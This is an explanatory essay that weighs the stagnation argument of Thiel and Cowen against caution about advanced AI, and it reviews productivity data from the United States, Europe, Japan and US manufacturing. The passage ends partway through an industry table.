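# Should the risk of economic stagnation weigh against caution about advanced AI?

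## What is the argument, and what terms does it use?

The stagnation argument is that technology outside computing has advanced slowly since about 1970, that this slow progress is itself dangerous, and that holding back AI would block the most promising way to speed it up. The two writers most closely associated with the argument are Peter Thiel, an American investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. Both made the claim about slow progress in 2011, more than a decade before ChatGPT, and later extended it to AI.

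Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Outside computing, technological progress has been slow since about 1970.
2. A long period of slow progress is dangerous.
3. Advanced AI is the likeliest remedy.
4. Caution about advanced AI would delay that remedy or forgo it.
5. Therefore caution has a cost, and anyone deciding for or against it must count that cost.

"Stagnation" means a long period in which technology and income per person grow slowly or not at all. Either can grow without the other, so it matters which one a writer means. "Advanced AI" means AI that matches or exceeds the best human experts across most work, including research. "Caution" covers any policy that slows, limits or halts the building of more capable AI, from a pause of a few weeks to a permanent ban. "Outside computing" refers mostly to the physical economy, which includes manufacturing,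 transport, construction, energy and medicine.

The conclusion in line 5 is only that caution has a downside, so most people who favour caution could accept it. Advocates of the argument often want a stronger conclusion, that the downside outweighs the danger of AI and that society should therefore press ahead. Reaching it takes three further estimates: how large the downside is, how large the danger is, and how much of the danger a given policy would remove. The four premises include none of these estimates, so someone can accept every premise and still favour a pause, much as a doctor can accept that drug trials delay useful medicines and still want the trials.

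The weak conclusion does not depend on stagnation. If advanced AI would cure diseases, postponing it would do harm even in a booming economy. The claims about slow and dangerous progress strengthen the case against delay because they imply that the world without AI would be worse than a comfortable status quo.

### Thiel's version

In *The End of the Future*, an October 2011 essay for the magazine *National Review*, Thiel compared the technology of the day with "the admittedly lofty hopes of the 1950s and 1960s". Travel was the clearest case. Speeds had risen for centuries, from sailing ships to railways to cars and aircraft, then fell when the supersonic Concorde was retired in 2003. Thiel blamed this partly on expensive fuel, which he saw as part of a larger failure in energy. Oil cost more in real terms than in the crisis of 1979–80, and nuclear electricity had never become "too cheap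 to meter", as the industry promised in 1954. Computing was the exception. In a passage that the blogger Pollack (2011) reproduced in *Whither Hence?*, Thiel contrasted the speedup in information technology with "the slowdown everywhere else" and wrote that computers had become the great hope for the technological future "by default".

Hopes are a poor measure of progress, since a technology can disappoint the readers of a 1964 issue of *Popular Science* and still improve steadily. Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel* picked out Thiel's second line of evidence, which is economic. He reasoned that scientific and technological progress ought to make people more prosperous, so if measured economic gains have been small, progress has perhaps been small as well. He allowed that other factors might offset the link, which is a large concession, because an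 ageing workforce or a financial crisis can stall incomes while research goes well. Incomes can also rise for a time without much new technology, and Thiel has used this to explain why so few people noticed the slowdown. In *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’*, a 2025 interview in The Spectator, he said that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher's deregulation and tax cuts gave growth a big lift, that globalisation under Bill Clinton and Tony Blair gave it another, and that neither lasted.

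In his 2011 essay, Thiel did not present AI as the remedy for stagnation. He granted that governments had once pushed science forward with great success, in the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, and complained that no American politician would now cut health spending to pay for biotechnology research, or welfare to pay for major engineering projects. AI had become central to his argument by 2025, when he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that society should try AI because the alternative was "total stagnation". That December he told The Spectator that if there was no other source of growth, "we would be out of our minds not to take it". *EA as Antichrist*, a summary of his views on a forum for effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI), says more bluntly that AI is the only promising technology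 for avoiding stagnation.

Yet Thiel expects fairly little of AI. He told Douthat that it was probably on the scale of the internet in the late 1990s. In the Spectator interview he doubted that it was big enough to close the American budget deficit, expected it to replace workers more than it helped them, and thought a few large companies might capture much of the return. He expected an America that embraced AI to be in "somewhat better shape" than a Europe that rejected it. New cures and new kinds of nuclear power would still require drug and reactor regulators to loosen their rules. In The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel* (2026) he said that "technology" now usually means computers, and that this could be called a failure of imagination. His case for AI therefore rests on the lack of alternatives, and it would be weaker if progress in drugs, reactors or construction could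 speed up without AI.

Thiel has also given ground on the claim that slow progress is dangerous. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a partial transcript of his conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, has him explaining that computing got ahead because computers were "mostly inert": what happened on the internet mostly stayed there, and regulators let it be. Other technologies frightened people, above all after the atomic bomb. Had every field kept accelerating, with hypersonic weapons and small modular reactors everywhere, Thiel said, the whole world might have blown up by now. He called the stagnation "partially protective" and, in the same breath, said that it had deranged society. Both can be true, but the concession means that the sign of the effect is open even for the argument's most prominent advocate. (Thiel has since added a political danger, that safety regulation could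 pave the way to a world state, a claim that Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, sets out.)

### Cowen's version

Cowen made the economic case in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He argued that the United States had grown fast by picking "low-hanging fruit": free land, a cluster of great inventions, and the gains from schooling bright children who would previously have had little education. By the 1970s most of this fruit was gone, and the typical family's income grew slowly from then on. Cowen did not think the slowdown would be permanent.

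Twelve years later he decided that the wait was over. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, a blog essay republished by the online newspaper *The Free Press*, Cowen (2023) observed that nearly all living Americans have known only a world in which their country was dominant abroad and technology did not change radically. He argued that AI was now bringing radical change, and that American dominance was under strain. He held that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, just as nobody who watched the printing press or fossil fuels arrive foresaw where they would lead. He therefore recommended "radical agnosticism" about predictions of doom, regarding every specific scenario as unlikely.

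Cowen himself raised an obvious objection to this argument, asking who would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He answered that staying on the ground is no longer possible, because the old stasis will end whatever anyone decides about AI. The useful question, he argued, is whether people get something in return for the upheaval, and he thought that with AI they do. It makes intelligence more widely available, it could help against other existential risks, and it could prolong American leadership, whereas waiting might hand the problem to China. He did not consider an international agreement to slow down a real option. He concluded that "we should take the plunge", but he also supported research on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it.

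Thiel and Cowen reach similar conclusions, but they disagree about what happens without AI. Thiel expects slow growth to continue for decades, while Cowen expects turmoil without any benefit from it. A reader who doubts that stagnation will persist can reject Thiel's version on those grounds, but would still need another reason to reject Cowen's.

Cowen's version has its own difficulty. If nobody can foresee the results of a radical technology, nobody can foresee that they will be good, yet he expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably. He relies on history, in which the printing press and fire turned out well on balance, but only people who survived could write that record. One commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk, AI*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objected more narrowly that ignorance about a technology's distant effects does not answer technical arguments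 about its immediate ones. An engineer can know that a reactor design is liable to melt down without knowing anything about the next century of nuclear power. Cowen would presumably reply that those who predict AI doom have not made their case to that standard. According to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen 2023), he argues that the worriers need a more convincing case, and that they are too ready to give up freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

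### The opposing view

The case for caution is that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's potential, and that nobody yet knows how to control such systems reliably. A society can recover from slow growth but not from extinction, so it should learn to control the technology before it builds much more of it. The introduction to Cowen's essay quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said when he left Google in 2023 that companies should not scale AI up further "until they have understood whether they can control it".

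By late 2026 this view had support inside the industry. Tuddenham (2026) reported in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called in September for developers to slow the pace of new capabilities so that safety work could catch up, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had backed the call. On a panel in November, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, asked for a pause in training the most capable models. According to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026), the brain-implant entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state".

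Amodei asked for a slower pace, Hendrycks for a pause, and Hinton for a conditional stop, which could last two years or forever depending on how hard AI is to control. Thiel's phrase "total stagnation" fits only a permanent stop. The economic loss from a shorter restraint can be calculated from growth rates.

### Measuring growth

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation. Over long periods it largely determines income per person, because the number of hours that people work changes much less than what they produce in an hour. It can rise for two quite different reasons. Workers may have more equipment, or they and their equipment may produce more than the same inputs did before. To separate the two, economists use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The economist Robert Solow gave the method its standard form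 in 1957. It rests on an identity:

output growth = TFP growth + *α* × capital growth + (1 − *α*) × labour growth

Here *α* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, traditionally about a third in rich countries. Suppose that in a year output grows by 3 percent, the capital stock by 4 percent and hours worked by 1 percent. Capital then accounts for 1.33 percentage points of growth (a third of 4) and labour for 0.67 (two thirds of 1). The remaining 1 point is TFP growth. Labour productivity, or output per hour, grows by about 2 percent (3 minus 1). Half of that comes from TFP and half from the increase in capital per hour worked.

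TFP is closer than labour productivity to what Thiel and Cowen mean by progress, because a country can raise its labour productivity without any new technology by buying many more machines of an old design. But statisticians don't observe TFP directly. They estimate its growth as the part of output growth that remains after they subtract the contributions of the inputs they can measure. That remainder also includes the effects of better management, workers moving to better firms, and any errors in the other figures. Slow TFP growth is therefore evidence of slow technological progress, but not proof.

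Small differences in growth rates matter because growth compounds. Income doubles in about 26 years at 2.7 percent annual growth and in about 47 years at 1.5 percent. Both rates are within the range of American labour productivity growth since the Second World War. After 50 years, income is 3.8 times its starting level at the faster rate and 2.1 times at the slower one, so people in the faster-growing economy have incomes 80 percent higher.

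### Delay and halt

The same two rates show how the effects of a delay differ from those of a halt. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI could raise the growth of income per person from 1.5 to 2.7 percent a year, starting today. The table shows the shortfall in income under three policies, compared with a world that goes ahead with advanced AI at once and suffers no catastrophe.

| Policy | Shortfall after 50 years | Shortfall after 100 years |
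|---|---|---|
| Delay of 5 years | 6% | 6% |
| Delay of 30 years | 30% | 30% |
| Permanent halt | 44% | 69% |

A delay postpones the benefits. Once it ends, income grows at the faster rate and the gap stops widening in percentage terms. The world stays permanently behind where it would otherwise have been, by about two years after the five-year delay and about thirteen after the thirty-year delay. Under a halt, the gap keeps widening for as long as the halt lasts. So even if a permanent halt would be ruinous, we can conclude very little from that about a five-year pause, unless there is reason to think the pause would not end.

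These numbers depend on the assumption that AI raises the growth rate. If AI instead raised income once, by say 20 percent, and growth then returned to 1.5 percent, a short delay would leave no lasting gap in income. A permanent halt would leave a gap, but it wouldn't widen in percentage terms.

Averages also hide who bears the loss. Someone who dies in the fourth year of a five-year delay, of a disease that AI would have helped to cure in the first, gets none of the postponed benefit, so for that person the delay is the same as a halt. Waiting is not necessarily safe either, because some dangers build up while the world stays at its present level of technology, though others come with the move to a new one. A permanent halt at today's level could itself come close to the definition of an existential catastrophe.

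## How much has productivity growth slowed since the 1970s?

The first premise of the stagnation argument is about technology, and productivity data are the longest-running numerical evidence for it. American output per hour has grown more slowly since about 1970 than in the previous half-century. Growth slowed around 1973, sped up for a time because of computers, and slowed again around 2005. It has picked up since late 2019, though it is too early to tell whether the change will last.

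### The American record

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, assembled productivity data for the whole American economy starting in 1890. In *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Gordon (2016) divided the data into three eras and found that output per hour grew more than a percentage point a year faster from 1920 to 1970 than before or since. Better schooling and additional equipment contributed about the same amount in every era, so nearly all of the difference came from total factor productivity (TFP), which grew almost three times as fast in the middle era as in the other two.

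Official statistics allow a closer look at the years since the Second World War. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy*, used them to compare three periods between 1948 and 2004. For recent decades, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives averages for each business cycle. (The Bureau is the US government agency that measures productivity.)

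| Period | Part of the economy | Output per hour, % a year | TFP, % a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | Whole economy | 1.5 | – | Gordon |
| 1920–1970 | Whole economy | 2.8 | – | Gordon |
| 1970–2014 | Whole economy | 1.6 | – | Gordon |
| 1948–1973 | Business | 3.3 | 2.2 | Baily and colleagues |
| 1973–1995 | Business | 1.6 | 0.5 | Baily and colleagues |
| 1995–2004 | Business | 3.3 | 1.7 | Baily and colleagues |
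| 1990–2000 | Private business, excluding farms | 2.2 | 0.9 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2000–2007 | Private business, excluding farms | 2.7 | 1.3 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2007–2019 | Private business, excluding farms | 1.5 | 0.6 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2019–2025 | Private business, excluding farms | 2.2 | 1.0 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

The periods overlap, and the three sources cover different things. Gordon's figures include government, where statisticians largely infer output from what the inputs cost and so assume almost no productivity growth. This is partly why figures for business alone are higher. The Bureau's periods follow business cycles, which avoids comparing a boom with a slump but splits the fast years of 1995–2004 between two rows. The 0.9 percent for 1990–2000 averages a poor half-decade and a very good one.

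In the first slowdown, after 1973, growth in business-sector output per hour fell by 1.8 percentage points. Slower growth in total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for 1.6 of those points. Firms kept adding equipment at nearly the same pace as before, and the workforce kept becoming better educated, but TFP growth fell by three quarters. Economists still disagree about why.

They agree much more about the revival. In the 1990s the chipmaker AMD began selling processors comparable to Intel's, and Intel responded by releasing faster chips sooner. Computers became better and cheaper, firms bought more of them, and capital per hour worked rose. Large retailers and wholesalers then used computers to reorganise their supply chains, which raised TFP outside the computer industry. According to Baily and colleagues, TFP in computer and electronics manufacturing grew by more than 10 percent a year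 between 1995 and 2004. From 2004 to 2023 it grew by 2.2 percent a year, and annual TFP growth in retail and wholesale trade fell from 2.6 percent to 0.2 percent.

The second break was therefore partly the end of that boom. Gordon (2018), in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*, placed it in 2006 and calculated that output per hour in the whole economy grew by only 0.97 percent a year over the next ten years, more slowly than in any earlier decade on record. The 2008 financial crisis cannot fully explain the slowdown, because Gordon compared years with similar unemployment, and other economists have found that the slowdown began before the crisis.

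A fall in hours worked per person also slowed income growth. Output per person grew by 0.35 percent a year in 2006–2016, 1.4 percentage points less than in 1970–2006. Slower productivity growth accounts for 0.78 of those points. The fall in hours accounts for the other 0.62, and it happened mostly because the large generation born after the war was retiring. Someone who infers the state of technology directly from incomes, as Thiel did in 2011, would therefore mistake the effect of these retirements for slower technological progress.

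Output per hour grew more slowly in 1970–2014 than in 1920–1970, but slightly faster than in 1890–1920, so on Gordon's series the exceptional period is 1920–1970. All of these rates are high by the standards of earlier centuries. Gordon cites research by the economic historian Stephen Broadberry and co-authors which found that British income per person grew by just 0.2 percent a year between 1270 and 1700. At 1.6 percent a year, American output per hour still doubled between 1970 and 2014, though it would have more than tripled at the 1920–1970 pace.

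### Europe and Japan

Other rich countries slowed down even more. Gordon's 2018 paper compares growth in output per hour across three regions, in percent a year:

| Period | United States | Western Europe | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1970 | 2.61 | 4.76 | 6.71 |
| 1970–1996 | 1.50 | 2.73 | 3.47 |
| 1996–2006 | 2.38 | 1.50 | 2.47 |
| 2006–2016 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 1.45 |

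Much of the fall in productivity growth since the 1950s and 1960s was inevitable, because Europe and Japan had been rebuilding after the war and adopting inventions that the United States had put to use between 1920 and 1950. A country that copies existing technology can grow very fast until it catches up, and then it has to slow down. The American record is therefore better evidence about the pace of new technology than the European or Japanese record.

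The changes after 1995 are harder to explain away. *The Past, Present and Future of European Productivity* (Bergeaud, 2024) compares TFP growth in the euro area and the United States. It uses the Long Term Productivity project, a database maintained by Antonin Bergeaud, Gilbert Cette and Rémy Lecat that measures TFP in 23 countries by the same method back to 1890. From 1975 to 1995, TFP grew by 1.5 percent a year in the euro area and 1.0 percent in the United States. During the computer boom of 1995–2005, the rate fell to 0.8 percent in the euro area and rose to 1.7 percent in the United States. From 2005 to 2022, it was 0.4 percent in the euro area and 0.6 percent in the United States.

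The revival largely missed Europe. Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2018), in *Long-Term Growth and Productivity Trends*, concluded that it never reached the euro area or Japan and that the United Kingdom felt it only slightly, although the Banque de France (2015) had counted the United Kingdom among the beneficiaries. European and Japanese firms could buy the same computers as American firms, yet their countries' productivity growth still slowed. A country's slow productivity growth may therefore reflect how little it uses new inventions rather than a shortage of them. This makes slow growth weaker evidence that technological progress has slowed, at least outside the leading economy.

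The database also suggests that American productivity growth began to slow well before 1970, earlier than the usual date. In its figures, American TFP grew by 2.5 percent a year in 1913–1950 and by 1.7 percent in 1950–1975, then slowed to 1.0 percent. Bergeaud and colleagues therefore say the decline started after the Second World War in the United States and after the 1973 oil shock elsewhere.

Bergeaud and colleagues call the division of productivity growth between TFP and capital "statistically fragile", partly because they have to assume that capital has the same weight in every country and every year. But the broad pattern, a large wave of growth in the middle of the twentieth century and a small one around 2000, doesn't depend on a narrow definition of TFP. In *Total Factor Productivity in Advanced Countries* (2017), the same three economists still found both waves after adjusting for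 education, the age of equipment, and the spread of electricity and computers.

In the newest international figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, output per hour grew by 1.8 percent a year in the United States between 1995 and 2024, and by 1.1 percent in both the European Union and Japan. The OECD estimates that the European Union therefore fell from about 90 percent of the American level in 2000 to 75 percent in 2024, and Japan from 73 percent to 62 percent. Using a different year's prices to compare the economies changes the size of these gaps but not the ranking. Across all OECD members, the median growth rate was about 2 percent a year in 2001–2007, 1.0 percent in 2008–2019 and 0.8 percent in 2020–2024.

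Europe shows little sign of matching the recent American revival in productivity growth. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) reports that in 2024 output per hour rose by 2.2 percent in the United States and 0.4 percent in France, but fell by 0.4 percent in Germany, 0.7 percent in the United Kingdom and 1.3 percent in Japan. Early estimates for 2025 are better, at 1.4 percent for the European Union and about 1.3 percent for Japan. But the Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that euro area output per hour in the first quarter of 2026 was only 2.0 percent higher than seven years earlier, which works out at about 0.3 percent a year.

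### Is the slowdown a failure of measurement?

Some economists suspect that the statistics miss many of the benefits of new technology and so overstate how much growth has slowed.

The first involves free goods. GDP values output at the price people pay for it. Suppose someone now uses a phone and two free websites instead of buying a camera, a road atlas and an encyclopaedia. That person may be better off, but those purchases no longer add to GDP.

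The second involves quality. Statisticians calculate growth in real output by subtracting the rise in prices from the growth in spending. If people spend $1,000 on laptops in each of two years, and the second year's laptops are 20 percent better, real output has risen by 20 percent. But if the price index treats the two models as the same product, measured growth will be zero. Price indexes have contained serious errors of this kind. Video recorders and mobile phones entered the American consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, when their prices had fallen by about 80 percent.

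Neither problem is new, however. If the statistics had always missed half a percentage point of growth a year, true growth would be half a point higher in every period, and the slowdown would be just as large. Measurement error can explain the slowdown only if the error grew by about as much as measured growth fell.

Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, worked out how large the error would need to be for the slowdown after 2004. In nonfarm business, output per hour grew by 0.711 percent a quarter in 1995–2004 and by 0.330 percent from 2005 to the third quarter of 2015. The difference, 0.381 percent, compounds over 43 quarters:

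1.00381⁴³ ≈ 1.178

Without the slowdown, output would have been nearly 18 percent higher. *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson 2016) uses a more cautious figure of 15 percent of GDP, because productivity in the rest of the economy may have slowed less. That is $2.7 trillion a year, or $8,400 for every American. For the slowdown to be an illusion, new products would have to have been giving the average person $8,400 a year in unrecorded benefits by 2015, on top of any unrecorded benefits people already enjoyed in 2004.

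Syverson tested that idea in four ways. If official statistics were missing growth from digital goods, the measured slowdown should be worst in countries that make or use the most digital technology. He found a slowdown in more than two dozen other rich countries, but its size was unrelated to how much digital technology they made or used. Next he collected published estimates of what the internet is worth to its users beyond what they pay. Most were less than a tenth of the missing output. The largest, which put a price on all the time people spend online, was about a third.

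His third test looked at the industries that would have produced the hidden output. If all of it came from firms that make and service digital technology, their real output would have to have grown by six times the measured amount, and their output per hour by 363 percent in eleven years. The last test compared two ways of measuring GDP, by adding up what the economy produces or what people earn from producing it. If firms were paying staff to make things that they then gave away, total income should exceed total output. It did, by about 0.4 percent of GDP a year after 2004. But the gap had opened in 1998, during the boom, and it came from unusually high profits, whereas the theory implies that it should come from wages. Syverson regarded none of the four tests as decisive alone. The second seems the most persuasive, because even a very generous allowance leaves two thirds of the slowdown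 unexplained.

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, corrected the statistics as well as they could to see how the slowdown would change. They used better price indexes for computers and communications equipment, adjusted software prices, counted more of firms' spending on intangible assets, and made rough allowances for internet access, online shopping, foreign trade and shale oil and gas. The corrections raised growth after 2004 but raised growth in 1995–2004 by more, so the slowdown in labour productivity became slightly larger.

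Correcting the official price index for computers changed TFP growth only slightly, and most of the slowdown of about one and a quarter percentage points remained. The index was wrong in both periods, and if anything more wrong in the second. But American GDP counts only production in the United States, and by the second period most computer production had moved abroad. The error therefore had less effect on measured American output, even though digital technology mattered more in 2014 than in 2000.

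Byrne and colleagues also checked whether a shift towards services, whose output is hard to measure, explained the slowdown. They recalculated TFP growth with every industry held at its 1987 share of the economy, and the result hardly changed. Productivity growth slowed in about two thirds of industries after 2004, and it slowed especially sharply in some that statisticians measure fairly well, such as retail and wholesale trade.

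They accepted that free digital services are valuable, but argued that the value arises mostly in people's own time, as it does when someone watches television or plays football with their children, and that GDP was never meant to count such things. This is a fair point about what GDP means, but it won't satisfy readers who care more about well-being than market output. Their other finding matters more to those readers: estimates of these gains are too small to make up for the loss of market growth.

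Both papers deal with the second break, and the evidence on the first is less complete. Zvi Griliches, a Harvard economist, pointed out in 1994 that the slowdown after 1973 was concentrated in industries whose output is hard to measure, so some of it may be measurement error. Gordon replies that the statistics understated growth even more before 1970. They captured little of the benefit of running water and indoor bathrooms, and the consumer price index did not cover cars until 1936. If he is right, correcting the errors would make the slowdown after 1970 larger. The OECD now reports that researchers broadly agree the slowdown is not just a statistical artefact.

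Even if the objection were correct, it would only partly weaken the stagnation argument, because most of the hidden growth would be in phones, software and websites, which Thiel already counts as the exception. A large measurement error would mean that people are better off than the figures imply, but it wouldn't change the lack of progress in aircraft speeds or electricity prices.

The measurement problem may also be getting worse again, because many people now use AI services that cost them little or nothing. The OECD describes online experiments in which Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, and colleagues asked Americans how much money they would accept to give up AI. The answers implied that the benefit to users rose substantially between July 2025 and March 2026. Syverson's tests end in 2015, so they can't rule out a growing error today. New international accounting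 rules will count more of what firms spend on data, software and AI, but most countries won't have statistics that follow them until the early 2030s.

### The pickup since 2019

American productivity growth has recovered from its low point. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest quarterly *Productivity and Costs* (2026), dated 8 December, puts growth in output per hour at 2.3 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019. An hour of work now produces about 5 percent more than it would have if growth had stayed at the earlier rate.

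The recent pickup is more a return to the average than a boom. Output per hour has grown by 2.2 percent a year since 1947, and it grew by almost 3 percent a year in both 1947–1973 and 1995–2004. Still, the pickup is a reason to doubt that the slow growth of the 2010s will continue. In 2016, Gordon forecast that productivity in the whole economy would grow by 1.2 percent a year until 2040, which looked reasonable for the rest of the decade. But the OECD's figures for the whole economy are 2.2 percent in 2024 and, on early estimates, 1.7 percent in 2025.

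The third quarter of 2026 was particularly strong, with output per hour rising at an annual rate of 4.9 percent. A month earlier the Bureau had estimated 3.6 percent. When one revision can change a figure by 1.3 points, a single quarter is poor evidence of anything. Over the full year to the third quarter, growth was 2.4 percent. (Manufacturing had no part in it: output per hour there fell slightly.)

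The pandemic also complicates the choice of starting point. When restaurants and shops closed in 2020, many low-paid workers lost their jobs, and average output per hour jumped because the people still at work produced more per hour than those who had left. The effect reversed when the laid-off workers returned. In an August 2026 note for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington, Syverson judged this swing to be probably mostly spurious. He found growth of about 2.2 percent a year starting from mid-2022, after the swing had passed, so the pickup doesn't depend on including the pandemic.

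Fleming (2026), in *Q1 2026*, was more optimistic and estimated that the underlying trend had reached 2.5 percent, the highest since the revival of 1997–2005. He used a statistical filter that separates a smooth trend from short-term ups and downs. Such filters are least reliable at the end of a series, where there are no later data to correct them. Fleming also questioned the hours data. The Bureau checks its job counts against state unemployment insurance records, which omit unauthorised immigrants because employers have to supply names and Social Security numbers. If these workers are missing from the count but still working, recorded hours will be too low and measured output per hour too high. He thought the effect might have grown in 2024 and 2025, but nobody has measured it.

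The evidence of a pickup is weaker for TFP. TFP grew by 1.0 percent a year in 2019–2025, up from 0.6 percent in 2007–2019, and this increase accounts for a little over half of the pickup in labour productivity growth. But TFP growth fell from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025. Labour productivity grew by 2.2 percent in 2025, and well over half of that came from additional capital and a more skilled workforce. The 2025 TFP figure is preliminary because the Bureau first sorts the newest year's capital into 6 asset types and later uses 90.

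The difference between the two measures matters for the stagnation argument. If output per hour is rising mainly because firms are buying so much equipment, growth will slow when they buy less. Only a lasting rise in TFP would suggest that the long slowdown in technological progress had ended. Even if we knew whether AI had caused any of the pickup, we would not know how long the pickup will last.

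### Has a period of fast growth begun?

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, a regional arm of the American central bank, tried to put a probability on this in May 2026. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) applies what statisticians call a regime-switching model. The model treats the economy as being, at any time, in one of two states or "regimes", with a high or a low average rate of productivity growth. In its simplest form:

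growth in a quarter = average growth in the current regime + random variation

Nobody can observe the regime directly. The model estimates from past data how fast productivity grows in each regime, how much that growth varies from quarter to quarter, and how often the economy switches. Regimes usually last for years, so the model starts each quarter with a high probability that the previous one has continued. It then calculates how likely the new growth figure would be under each regime and adjusts the probabilities accordingly.

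An example with invented numbers shows why the answer changes slowly. Suppose growth averages 3 percent in the high regime and 1.5 percent in the low one, quarterly growth varies around those averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the two regimes seem equally likely at first. A quarter of 4.9 percent growth would raise the probability of the high regime from 50 to only about 61 percent. A quarter of 3.6 percent, the Bureau's first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, would raise it to 56 percent. The two averages are only half a standard deviation apart, so it takes many good quarters to tell the regimes apart.

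With data up to the end of 2025, the economists' model gave a 57 percent probability of the high-growth regime using labour productivity and 21 percent using total factor productivity (TFP). Their TFP measure also corrects for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, since a busy factory can look more productive without any improvement in its methods. Neither result is strong enough to show that fast growth has begun, and the lower one comes from the measure more closely tied to technology.

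The economists then tested what the model would have shown during the last revival. With today's data, which include the years that followed, it easily identifies the late 1990s as a period of fast growth. They ran it again using only data up to 1997. The probabilities of fast growth were rising, and were higher for labour productivity than for TFP, much as they are now, but neither measure showed clearly that a boom was under way. The boom had begun about two years earlier and would last about seven more. Someone in 1997 would have been even less certain, because the economists used revised government figures that were not available then.

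So the 21 percent is weak evidence against a new boom and no evidence for one. The comparison uses a single episode, chosen because a boom followed. A fair test would also count the times when labour productivity grew faster than TFP for a year or two and no boom followed. Even a correct prediction of a fast-growth regime wouldn't settle the longer-run question, since the last one ended after about nine years and the slowest decade on record followed.

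## Has the physical economy done worse than the digital one?

Thiel's complaint is usually described as progress in "bits" (software and data) but stagnation in "atoms" (energy, transport, manufacturing and medicine). National averages can't test it because they combine the two. Some physical industries have stagnated, but the physical economy as a whole has not. Construction has made little or no progress since about 1970, and airliners are slightly slower than they were in the 1960s. But American factories raised their output per hour quickly until the 2000s, and solar panels, batteries, rockets and some medicines have improved greatly.

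### Manufacturing

Output per hour in American manufacturing has grown by only 0.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), and it grew by 0.1 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. Yet the average since the start of 1987 is 2.0 percent. All three figures can be right only if growth before 2007 was fast. Leaving compounding aside, 39.5 years at 2.0 percent add up to 79 percentage points of growth. The 12 years to 2019 contributed 1.2 points and the 6.75 years since then 2.0, so the rest must have come in the 20.75 years up to the end of 2007:

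(79 − 1.2 − 2.0) ÷ 20.75 ≈ 3.7 percent a year

Figures for separate business cycles show the same pattern. In March 2026 the BLS put growth at 3.7 percent a year in 1990–2001 and 4.7 percent in 2001–2007. By this measure, manufacturing began to stagnate more than three decades later than those who make the argument say.

Total factor productivity (TFP) points to an earlier date. Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues found in *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* (2025) that nearly all measured TFP growth in manufacturing since 1987 came from a few computer-related industries. In the rest of manufacturing, measured TFP has hardly moved since 1990. Output per hour could still rise there because firms bought more equipment and more ready-made parts. A carmaker that buys its seats instead of sewing them needs fewer hours per car, even without any new technology. According to BLS's *Total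 Factor Productivity for Detailed Industries* (2026), this switch to purchased inputs was the leading source of growth in the 78 manufacturing industries whose output per hour rose between 1987 and 2023. Critics of Thiel can therefore cite output per hour, but TFP supports his view and is the better measure of technology.

However, part of the flat TFP record is a measurement error. American statisticians adjust consumer prices for quality more thoroughly than the producer prices they use to calculate factory output. *Product Quality Improvement and US Manufacturing Productivity* (2025), an NBER summary of the same research, reports that television prices fell by 15.4 percent a year between 1997 and 2023 on the consumer measure but by only 3.0 percent on the producer measure. When Atalay and colleagues corrected for such gaps, they found that manufacturing TFP grew faster than the official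 figures show, but its growth still slowed from 2.2 percent a year in 1997–2009 to 0.6 percent in 2009–2023. Outside computers and electronics, corrected TFP rose slowly, by about 18 percent over 26 years.

The slowdown was also broad. Gordon and Ryu's *Does the Import Invasion Explain the Disappearance of Productivity Growth* (2026) divides manufacturing into 19 industries and finds that output per hour grew more slowly after 2005 in all of them, including computers. Between 1987 and 2023, TFP rose in 56 of 86 more narrowly defined industries, though usually by less than 1 percent a year. It fell in 70 of the 86 in 2023, but a single year mostly reflects the business cycle.

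The industries differ a great deal, as BLS's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) shows. These are growth rates of output per hour, in percent a year:

| Industry | 1987–2025 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripheral equipment | 13.0 | 5.5 |
| Oil and gas extraction | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| Iron and steel mills | 1.8 | −3.1 |
| Sawmills | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Food | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| Cement and concrete products | −0.6 | −3.0 |
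| Pharmaceuticals | −0.8 | −0.7 |

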